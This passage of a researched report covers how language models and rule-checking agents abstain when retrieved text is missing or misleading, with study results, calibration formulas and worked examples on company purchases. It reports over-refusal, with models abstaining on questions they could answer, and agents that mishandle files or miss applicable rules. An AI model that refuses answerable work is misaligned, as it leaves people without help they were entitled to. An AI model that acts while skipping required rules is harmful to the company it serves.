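Some of this decline is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. The increase in errors is more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that any added text makes a model more confident. Questions with insufficient context may also be harder, which could explain part of this very large increase.

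Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also lose correct answers. The larger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. The researchers believe most of these answers came from what the models had learned in training. Others were to yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess, or to questions where the text supplied one missing link in a chain of facts.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine two signals. A small model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model rates its own confidence. A simple statistical model uses both to predict the risk that the answer will be wrong, and the system abstains if that risk is above a chosen threshold. In the best case, this raised accuracy on the questions the system answered by more than 10% compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma on one set of multi-step questions, adding the sufficiency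 label brought no improvement.

### Mixing helpful and unhelpful passages

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave small Llama and Qwen models simple factual questions and varied the number of helpful passages, which contain the answer, and unhelpful ones, which only resemble the question.

They sampled 16 answers to each question, and one of their measures of confidence was the share that agreed with the most common answer. They scored confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

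| Passages | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |

Scores were worse with only unhelpful passages than with no passages. Including one helpful passage improved them sharply, even among 19 unhelpful ones. Part of the improvement is because a helpful passage makes the question easy. A model that is nearly always right and nearly always confident gets a good Brier score, even if its confidence would not fall on questions it can't answer.

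The harm from unhelpful passages is less certain, because it was small for Qwen and depended on the measure. When the models stated their confidence in words, their scores were better with ten unhelpful passages than with none, under all four prompts and in both languages.

Zhou and colleagues also found that unhelpful passages made models abstain from questions they could have answered from memory, which the researchers call over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B abstained from 2.7% of all questions without passages and 36.3% with ten unhelpful ones. Joren and colleagues found that text reduced abstention. The results may differ because Qwen rarely abstained without text, whereas Claude and Gemini abstained from most questions, and because Joren's contexts often contained the answer.

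The researchers then tried two kinds of training. R-tuning teaches a model to respond "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training examples. They tested the resulting models with ten unhelpful passages. (The right-hand column follows from other rates that they publish.)

| Training | Abstained when it knew the answer | Abstained when it did not |
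|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 37% |
| R-tuning | 68% | 76% |
| In-context, unhelpful passages | 27% | 58% |
| In-context, helpful passages | 0% | 0% |

Before training, the model's abstentions had almost no relation to whether it could answer the question. R-tuning mainly made it abstain more often. Training with unhelpful passages taught it to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but even when one of the ten passages was helpful, it abstained on 17% of the questions it could have answered from memory. The untrained model abstained on none.

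Newer models can also abstain too much. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant for scientific groups, reports that Qwen3.6 abstained on 74.9% of questions when it received five retrieved abstracts and 22.6% when it received none. For Qwen3.8, the figures were 49.8% and 4.0%. *MuninAI* attributes this to models treating the abstracts as authoritative and concluding that the information wasn't available. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions even though the answer was in the retrieved text.

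### Missing and misleading evidence

A simple instruction can prevent most unsupported answers when the evidence is missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the supportive condition, all five passages contained the evidence. In the missing condition, none contained the answer, although the search had ranked them highly. In the misleading condition, Setiawan took a passage with the right answer, replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, and added four passages with no answer. For example, for a question about who sang a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer".

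The models should have abstained in both the missing and the misleading conditions. Setiawan compared three instructions and two additional checks, which compare the result with what the model answers from memory:

| Method | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
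| Reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with memory | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With an explicit instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but when it was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers. Setiawan concludes that such an instruction makes a model check whether the text is sufficient, not whether it is correct. Longer reasoning about sufficiency made little difference because the planted text was sufficient.

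The memory checks caught more errors but also discarded many correct answers. They depend on the model's memory being reliable, and one model had so little relevant knowledge that the checks hardly changed its results on multi-step questions. All three models have at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

*RefusalBench* also tests less obvious ways that evidence can fall short. It starts with questions that models answered correctly and alters the question or the text to create one of six defects: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. For example, the text might give two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income. Language models made the alterations by following 176 different instructions, and the benchmark includes only altered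 cases that every checking model approved.

The alterations come in three strengths. The mildest leave the question answerable, so a model can't succeed by always abstaining. When it abstains, it must also give the right reason.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models. With one document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, abstained for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that required abstention. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the highest score was DeepSeek-R1's 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the single-document cases that required it, but it also abstained on more than 60% of the answerable questions.

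Abstaining for the wrong reason also counts as a failure, so the low scores don't mean that models answered all the other defective questions. The reason still matters, because an agent should respond differently when rules conflict than when a rule may be missing. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Expected calibration error

To measure whether confidence matches accuracy, researchers often use expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

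ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 95% confident in 60 of them, and 48 of those, or 80%, are right. It is 55% confident in the other 40, and 26 of those, or 65%, are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points in the first bin and 10 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

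The model in this example is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and both errors raise its ECE. But ECE doesn't measure how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. This model answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly, so it would have had a perfect ECE of zero if it had reported 74% confidence every time.

Muhamed and colleagues asked models for their confidence and found an expected calibration error of 0.406 to 0.580 on answers and 0.226 to 0.519 on abstentions. The models were therefore poorly calibrated on both, though less so on abstentions. They reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of their responses, although only 40% to 69% were correct.

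### Training with rewards for confidence and abstention

A common way to train a model to abstain is to give it a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model then loses no more for a confident error than for a hesitant one, and it gets the same reward for abstaining from a question it could answer as from one it couldn't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adjust the rewards for both differences. For each training question, their method works as follows:

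1. The model reads the question and retrieved passages and produces 32 responses.
2. A program separates the abstentions from the answers and checks the answers against the known correct one.
3. Each answer receives a reward of 2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence c is the average probability the model gave to the words or parts of words in its answer.
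4. The program estimates q, the probability that the model's answers to this question are right less than half the time. It starts with no preference between high and low accuracy and updates on the answers in the group.
5. Each abstention receives a reward of 0.5(2q − 1).
6. Training makes responses with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely.

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives −1.405, while one given with 30% confidence receives −1.045. Suppose 22 of the 32 responses are abstentions. If two of the other ten responses are right, q is about 0.97 and each abstention receives about 0.47, but if eight are right, q is about 0.03 and each abstention receives about −0.47. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it usually gets wrong.

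In tests of trained Llama and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 30.8%, from 0.349 to 0.242. Confidence and accuracy still differed by 24 percentage points on average. This ECE covers only answers, not abstentions.

For Llama on one set, Natural Questions, the published scores imply these outcomes:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
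|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| CalibraRL | 27% | 12% | 61% |

Training removed about two thirds of the wrong answers without noticeably reducing the number of correct ones. On TriviaQA, another dataset, it also raised Qwen's share of correct answers from about 58% to 63%.

### Testing whether an answer survives a different search

Another approach estimates confidence without training the model. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, study systems that search several times and reason between searches. An early search that returns the wrong documents can send everything after it in the wrong direction. If a model only rewrites its final answer a few times, it may repeat the same mistake and appear confident. Their method, R2C, varies the path that led to the answer:

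1. The system answers the question normally, recording each thought and search.
2. R2C picks one of three changes at random. It can reword a search, make the model treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and search again, or have it check the final answer against the documents.
3. It applies the change to a randomly chosen step, or to the last step if it is checking the answer.
4. The system continues from there, with new searches if necessary, until it reaches an answer.
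5. After several such runs, ten in the main tests, the share that agree with the original answer becomes the confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the system abstains.

Together, the runs for one question retrieved about 25 different documents, compared with about 16 for the closest alternative. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 77% for the next-best method.

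In the abstention test, R2C made the right decision for 80.3% of questions, against 75.4% for the next best method. The underlying systems answered only 28% of the questions correctly on average, so always abstaining would have been right about 72% of the time. On the hardest set, Musique, R2C did about as well as always abstaining. With Search-R1, for example, R2C was right 84.4% of the time, against 84.0% for always abstaining. On the two easier sets, R2C with Search-R1 beat always abstaining by 15 to 19 percentage points.

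### A missing answer and a missing rule

When someone asks which laboratory had room 404 and no passage names a laboratory, the passages clearly lack the answer. But the wellness agent can complete its task, renewing a contract, with the four clauses it has, and nothing in those clauses or the order indicates that a fifth applies.

The definition of sufficient context doesn't help an agent notice that it has missed a norm. Suppose the question is "May I renew this contract?", one retrieved clause permits renewals, and the other three set conditions that the order meets. "Yes" is then a plausible answer given the text, so the context counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues also had their small model examine long contexts in pieces and label the whole context sufficient if any piece was. This makes sense for a question that one passage can answer, but an agent can't tell from any single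 clause that the other 1,199 don't matter.

The near-perfect abstention that Setiawan found with missing evidence therefore probably doesn't carry over to missed rules. The misleading condition is the closer comparison, because the text supports a wrong answer. A missed rule could be even harder to detect, because all four clauses are genuine and the model has no memory of the private rule book to compare them with. At most, it might know that companies often want lawyers to review contracts involving health data.

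A helpful passage could also lead an agent to stop searching too early. With one helpful passage among ten, the untrained Qwen model in the study by Zhou and colleagues never abstained, and it was right 86% of the time. One good passage is a sound reason to answer a simple factual question, but if five clauses apply to an order, an agent that has found one still needs the other four. If models use the same cue for rules, an agent that has found four applicable clauses will be less likely to keep looking than one that has found none. None of these studies tested this directly, but it fits the washing machine case, where the agent stopped at the general return policy.

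Asking the model whether the retrieved clauses are complete reveals that some may be missing, but the test is too strict. Twenty search results can't show that no other clause applies, so a model that judged completeness correctly would abstain on every order, even one for a box of pens.

More specific questions are more promising. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the text only partly covers, where a model must answer the covered parts and abstain from the rest. It notes that earlier tests score a single answer per question. The wellness company could divide every renewal into separate questions, such as who approves the spending, whether the contract needs a tender and whether a lawyer must review it. If no retrieved clause mentioned lawyers, the agent could notice the gap and search again, though somebody would still have to know which questions to ask.

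Models can fail to notice that retrieved text lacks part of the answer, even when the omission is obvious. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was asked about the sentences of two defendants. The retrieved text gave only one defendant's sentence, and the system reported it without mentioning the other. In another case, the system was asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The text said nothing about fundraising that month, and the system answered that the company had raised none.

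The second example suggests asking the agent to quote the clause that settles a question, so that the answer stays blank if the clause is missing. An agent asked only "Does a lawyer need to review this?" may answer "no" because the text doesn't mention review.

Sometimes an agent can tell from the retrieved text alone that it has missed a rule. For example, it might retrieve a clause requiring legal approval for "category A suppliers" but not the definition of that term, or a clause that refers to a section it hasn't read. Findings from question answering should transfer best to these cases, and an instruction to abstain or search again could be quite effective.

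Excessive caution is also a problem for a company's agent, but over-refusal should be measured differently. Zhou and colleagues count it as an error when a model abstains although it knows the answer from memory. That is reasonable for general knowledge, but a company usually doesn't want its agent to act on remembered or guessed rules, so abstaining when the rule book provides no answer would often be correct. A better measure for the company would be how often the agent abstains when the retrieved clauses and the facts settle the case.

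Training like CalibraRL's could teach an agent which kinds of orders often involve rules it misses, but only if someone supplies the correct decisions, which the audit of past actions described earlier could provide. Rewarding completed renewals instead would reward the agent even when it missed a sign-off clause, because the renewal would still go through.

R2C's varied searches could also help, but agreement is the wrong way to combine their results. Suppose the agent makes ten varied runs. In nine, it concludes that it can renew the contract. In the other, it finds the sign-off clause and concludes that a lawyer must approve it. Confidence in renewing is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.9 the agent goes ahead. On a factual question, a single dissenting run is probably a mistake, but here the dissenting run found the deciding clause that the other nine missed.

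The agent should therefore collect every clause that any run finds and check whether each one applies. If each run had an independent 20% chance of finding the sign-off clause, at least one of ten would find it 89% of the time, but a vote among the runs would almost always exclude it. But real runs are not independent, because searches that share an embedding model tend to miss the same clauses.

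## How far to trust a finding that no rule applies

Even an agent that combines many different searches will sometimes finish without an applicable clause. How much that result is worth depends on three figures:

- p is the share of actions of this kind to which at least one rule in the rule book applies.
- r is the chance that the agent finds at least one applicable rule when one exists.
- s is the chance that the agent finds none when none exists.

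Here, finding a rule means that the search returns it and the agent opens it and recognises that it applies. Mistaking an irrelevant clause for an applicable one lowers s. An audit of past actions can supply all three figures.

### The probability that no rule applies

Suppose p is 0.30, r is 0.70 and s is 0.95, and the company's agent handles 1,000 purchases:

| | A rule applies | No rule applies | Total |
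|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finds a rule | 210 | 35 | 245 |
| Agent finds none | 90 | 665 | 755 |

The agent finds no rule for 755 purchases and is right about 665 of them, or 88%. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

P(no rule applies | none found) = (1 − p)s / [(1 − p)s + p(1 − r)]

The term (1 − p)s is the share of all actions where no rule exists and the agent finds none, here 66.5%. The term p(1 − r) is the share where a rule exists and the agent misses it, here 9%. If r rose to 0.95, misses would fall from 9% to 1.5% of all actions, and the probability that no rule exists when the agent finds none would rise to 98%.

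An agent that never searched and always answered "none" would already be right 70% of the time in this example. That starting point matters a great deal:

| p | No search | r = 0.70 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 68% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 26% | 68% |

If some rule nearly always applies to a given kind of action, a search that finds none has probably failed. An empty result is therefore quite good evidence that no rule applies to buying a box of pens, but poor evidence that none applies to signing a contract with a new kind of supplier.

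The figure for s matters less. If it fell from 0.95 to 0.60, the 88% would fall only to 82%.

An average r can be misleading, because agents find some kinds of rule much more easily than others. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein's search rarely found rules that require a check before acting. If r were 0.10 for such rules and p were still 0.30, the probability that no rule applies would be 71%, barely higher than without a search.

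p also has to reflect what the agent knows about the case. Once the wellness agent learns that the supplier stores health data, p for the legal sign-off rule is 1. The formula then gives zero whatever r is, so an empty search can't justify concluding that the renewal doesn't need a lawyer.

### When the agent has found some of the rules

The wellness agent found four of the five applicable clauses, so its result wasn't empty. This counts as a success in the figure r, which depends only on whether the agent found at least one.

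If an agent finds each of five applicable rules independently with probability 0.8, it finds at least one 99.97% of the time but all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To find all five 95% of the time, it would have to find each one about 99% of the time.

The 33% depends on the misses being independent. If the agent tended to miss several rules in the same orders, it could find every rule in up to 80% of orders, but it would miss more rules in each of the remaining orders, on average.

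Finding four clauses is also weak evidence that there isn't a fifth. Suppose half of all renewals like this one have four applicable clauses and half have five, and the agent has a 0.8 chance of finding each clause. It finds all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the renewals that have four. It finds exactly four in 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, also 41%, of the renewals that have five. After finding four clauses, the agent therefore still has a 50% chance of having missed one. If it found each clause 95% of the time, that chance would be 20%.

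The company would get a more useful answer by applying the formula to one requirement at a time. For legal review, p would be the share of renewals that need a lawyer, and r the chance that the agent finds the requirement when it exists. If p is 0.10, r is 0.80 and s is 0.95, a finding that no lawyer is needed is right 98% of the time. Even so, 20 of every 1,000 renewals would need a lawyer but go ahead without one.

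### Tests of "none applies"

Contract review offers a fairly direct test, because reviewers often have to say that a contract lacks a certain kind of clause. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on 510 commercial contracts, asking about 41 kinds of clause, such as caps on liability. The models had the full text of each contract, so the test measures reading rather than search.

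The reliability of a "not present" answer can be calculated from the published error rates and p, the share of clauses that are present. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives p as 0.30 for the test portion of the same dataset. The last column below shows how reliable the answer would be if 90% of the clauses were present and the error rates stayed the same.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Present clauses missed | "Not present" answers right, p = 0.30 | The same, p = 0.90 |
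|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 4.5% | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 11.6% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.5% | 10.8% | 95% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 92% | 36% |

Llama had the highest accuracy but missed four times as many clauses as Gemini. Most of the clauses the models were asked to find were absent, so a model could raise its accuracy by answering "not present" more readily. A company that chose the most accurate model would get the least reliable "not present" answers.

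*ContractEval* tested 19 models from around mid-2025 and found that their rates of false "no related clause" answers ranged from zero to 31%. Gemma 3 4B had the zero rate but was one of the worst models overall, probably because it nearly always returned some text. The two models compared by clause type scored close to zero on several rare but important clauses, including the notice required to stop a renewal, and the averages hide this.

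Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models on citations in US court opinions. Each model read a passage that cited an earlier case and chose which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the court cited that case for. Demir added the option "none". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the right answer.

The table shows three of the ten models. Jev and pplx-decider are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The last column follows from the other two.

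| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | "None" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 87% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 92% |

Demir describes Jev as the most cautious decision model because it chose a wrong holding least often. But Jev also wrongly answered "none" for a quarter of the items that had a correct holding. A lawyer checking citations would only need an extra lookup after such an error, but it is the dangerous error for an agent deciding whether a rule restricts its action.

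*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a provision is missing. It used 3,395 multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law, each of which requires two linked provisions to answer. For example, one provision limits the openings on a "windowless floor" to 1/30 of the floor area, and another defines how to measure that area. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the right answer was "cannot be determined".

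When one of the two provisions was missing, GPT-4o abstained 72% of the time, and four smaller models did so 43% to 54% of the time. With both provisions, the five models still abstained on 4% to 13% of the questions. These models are older, and newer ones may do better. After further training on legal text, two Qwen models abstained less often when a provision was missing, although the training improved their answers when they had both.

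This experiment tests whether a model can say it doesn't know, not whether it can establish that no rule applies. It is also easier than the wellness case, because the provision the models could see depended on the missing one.

Tests of compliance checking are smaller. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a checker that correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to a lender's policy. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 96%. An expert examined only selected findings, so the test doesn't show how often the checker was right when it reported no problem.

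No study appears to have scored agents on their own judgments that no rule applies to an action they are about to take. *Harness-IF* (2026) comes close, since it grades coding agents on each instruction as "pass", "fail" or "not applicable". But the grades are based on the record of the run, and the agent doesn't have to say whether an instruction applies. Yuan and colleagues have agents state when each rule applies, but they ask which rules a question requires, which assumes that there are some. Contract review and citation checking are the best available substitutes, but neither includes the search for rules that might apply.

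### Measuring calibration for no-rule judgments

A company can adapt the audit of past actions to test these judgments:

1. Before each action, the agent records whether any rule applies and how confident it is.
2. A reviewer audits a random sample of the cases where the agent answered "none", without seeing the agent's answer or confidence.
3. The company groups the judgments by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right.

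The last step is the same calculation as expected calibration error, but for no-rule judgments alone. Including the agent's other judgments can hide overconfidence in these. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in each of 1,000 judgments. In 900 cases it concludes that a rule applies, and it is right 880 times. In the other 100 it concludes that none applies, and it is right 70 times. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so its expected calibration error is zero, but its no-rule judgments are overconfident by 25 percentage points.

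Demir trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate Jev's probabilities and another on the correct answers. Their overall expected calibration errors were almost identical, at 0.025 and 0.023, but the published error rates imply that 56% of the imitator's "none" answers were right, compared with 80% of the other copy's. The imitator wasn't necessarily overconfident in those answers, since it may have given them a probability of about 56%, but the overall error can't show whether it did.

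Overall accuracy hides similar differences. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether contracts support, contradict or don't mention certain statements. In a sample of 93 judgments, Jev correctly judged 92% of the contradicted statements and 60% of the unmentioned ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 66% and 85%.

As with the miss rate, the company needs a large enough sample and should check each kind of purchase separately. An agent that always stated 88% confidence could be well calibrated on average but underconfident about pens and overconfident about new contracts.

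The reviewer's answers need checking too, because people may apply rules that the rule book doesn't contain. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had a model judge whether the benchmark's answers followed from the policies it supplied, contradicted them, or concerned something the policies didn't cover. Only 28 of 50 answers on compliance followed from the policy, although the model may have misjudged some of the others. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a gap in a policy can look like an agent's error. So if a reviewer rejects an agent's finding that no rule applies, the company should ask the reviewer which clause the agent missed.

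### A third answer

Many checkers can only allow or block an action. *PolicyGuard* uses a prompt with two verdicts, "pass" and "block", and counts a required step as unmet if the agent never performed it. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. If a project's instructions say "Use pnpm", a tool for installing software packages, the system blocks three alternatives everywhere, though developers can override it. Blocking by default is safe, but it doesn't identify the missing information.

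A more useful system would have three possible answers:

- "Rule found" means that the agent has identified a rule and the facts that make it apply.
- "No rule applies" means that the agent has checked the whole rule book and ruled out every clause, or that the estimated probability is above a threshold the company has set.
- "Undetermined" means that the agent lacks a fact on which a rule depends, or hasn't covered enough of the rule book.

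An agent should give an answer for each requirement, not one for the whole action. The wellness agent could report that it had found the rule on budget approval but had not yet determined whether legal review was needed. It should also say why a requirement is undetermined. If a fact is missing, the agent can look it up or ask for it. If it has searched too little of the rule book, it needs to search more.

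*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report by a Shanghai company and Tongji University, describes a design along these lines. The system turns the records and experience of skilled workers into rules and procedures for agents. For each case, it treats a rule's applicability as true, false or unknown, and it uses two different standards:

- To remain a candidate, a rule's applicability must be true or unknown.
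- To be used, its applicability must be true.

An agent that doesn't know whether a rule applies can therefore treat the rule as a reason to ask a question, without letting it determine the action. In the report's example from workplace injury mediation, the only information in a record is that "insurance exists". Commercial and statutory insurance require different procedures, so the agent has to find out which kind it is before following either procedure.

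Unknown rules kept as candidates can still rank poorly, because the system ranks candidates by relevance. The sign-off clause, for example, could remain a candidate but rank too low for the agent to read it. To address this, the system separately checks mandatory conditions, whatever their search rank, and blocks the action if any of them is unknown.

Under this design, the wellness company could mark the legal sign-off clause as mandatory. The system would then check it before every renewal. If the supplier's record didn't show whether the supplier stored health data, the renewal would wait until someone found out. But the company would have to mark the right clauses in advance and describe their conditions accurately. If it marked all 1,200, the agent would again have to check the whole rule book for every order, and gaps in the records could block many orders.

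The evidence for the design is indirect. On 177 professional questions, an agent using the complete system scored 89.58 out of 100, compared with 79.75 for the same model with ordinary search over the source material. A language model did the scoring. The test also compared entire systems, so it doesn't show how much the treatment of unknown and mandatory rules contributed to the higher score.

### Searching again, asking or going ahead

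An agent with an undetermined answer can search again, ask a person or go ahead. Decision theorists would compare the value of the information with its cost, an approach that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. A further check is worthwhile if

q × d × L > C

Here q is the chance that the agent has missed a rule, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the harm that finding it would prevent, and C is the burden of the check, including any delay.

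Suppose a different kind of search costs $1 and finds 40% of the rules that the agent missed. Asking a lawyer costs $150 and reveals 95% of whatever is still missing. With invented figures for the harm, three orders might look like this:

| Order | Chance of a missed rule | Harm | Value of another search | Value of then asking a lawyer | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of pens | 1.6% | $20 | $0.13 | $0.19 | Go ahead |
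| Routine software renewal | 12% | $1,000 | $48 | $71 | Search, then go ahead |
| Contract involving personal data | 12% | $50,000 | $2,400 | $3,600 | Search, then ask |

The chances of a missed rule come from the earlier formula, with p set to 0.05 for the pens and 0.30 for the others. In the cases with a 12% chance, if the second search also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7.5%, which is why paying $150 for the lawyer's time isn't worthwhile for the routine renewal. If the company can easily reverse an action, L is smaller and going ahead is easier to justify.

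A confidence threshold alone would treat the software renewal and the personal-data contract alike, since the agent is equally unsure about both. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of agents that ask for clarification whenever their confidence is below a fixed level. Their method weighs the expected benefit of each question against the burden on the user. On tasks including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. Those tasks involved unclear requests rather than missed rules, and the benefit of asking is harder to estimate when the agent doesn't know what it has missed.

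If the agent just repeats its earlier search, d is close to zero, and even a $1 search may not be worth it. Zhang and colleagues tested repetition in contract review by asking four models each question 12 times. When a model gave the same answer all 12 times, that answer was right 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. A majority vote among three answers changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points on the main set of 93 questions, with no clear benefit for any model.

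Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models judge whether a rule was clear enough to check without further judgment. When the models tended to make different mistakes, 97% to 99% of the rules they all called checkable were checkable. On a set where they made the same mistakes, the figure was 83%.

In Demir's experiment, the best policy depended on how much worse a wrong citation was than an unnecessary review by a person. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation for 18.4% of items and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. The second model was therefore worth using if a wrong citation was more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. When Demir assumed that it was ten times as bad, the best policy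 for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person.

### The case against asking every time

A company could avoid these estimates by having the agent ask a person whenever it finds no rule. In the example of 1,000 purchases, the agent would ask 755 questions, and 665 of them (88%) would be unnecessary. Each of those purchases would wait for an answer, and the people answering would soon learn that there was usually no rule to find.

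Software developers who work with AI agents described, in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), clicking through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

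Unnecessary questions about pens can make the lawyer in the earlier example read every question less carefully, including those about the company's most important contracts. If the lawyer properly read only one request in five, the chance of catching a missed rule would fall from 95% to 19%, and asking about the $50,000 contract would be worth about $700 instead of $3,600.

Careless approvals are also poor evidence of what the company permits. If a manager has approved 50 renewals without reading them, an agent that learns from those approvals may conclude that renewals never need a lawyer. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval can reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

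Asking only about risky actions should reduce the burden, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found no commercial product that adapted its checks to risk like this. More common approaches have weaknesses too. If users can tell an agent to "always allow" something, they answer fewer questions, but the agent gradually gains more freedom than they may realise. Approving a whole plan takes fewer decisions than approving each step, but the plan might not show that a rule will become relevant partway through.

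The wording of the question also matters. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) shows that people can see a request without understanding it. A manager asked "Approve this renewal?" has to work out what might be wrong, but one asked "Does this supplier store health data?" can answer with a fact that could change the decision. *KUPAS MASTER* limits its questions to facts of this kind. An agent that has missed the sign-off clause wouldn't know to ask about health data, but it could tell the manager that it hadn't checked the chapter on data protection and ask whether that chapter might matter.
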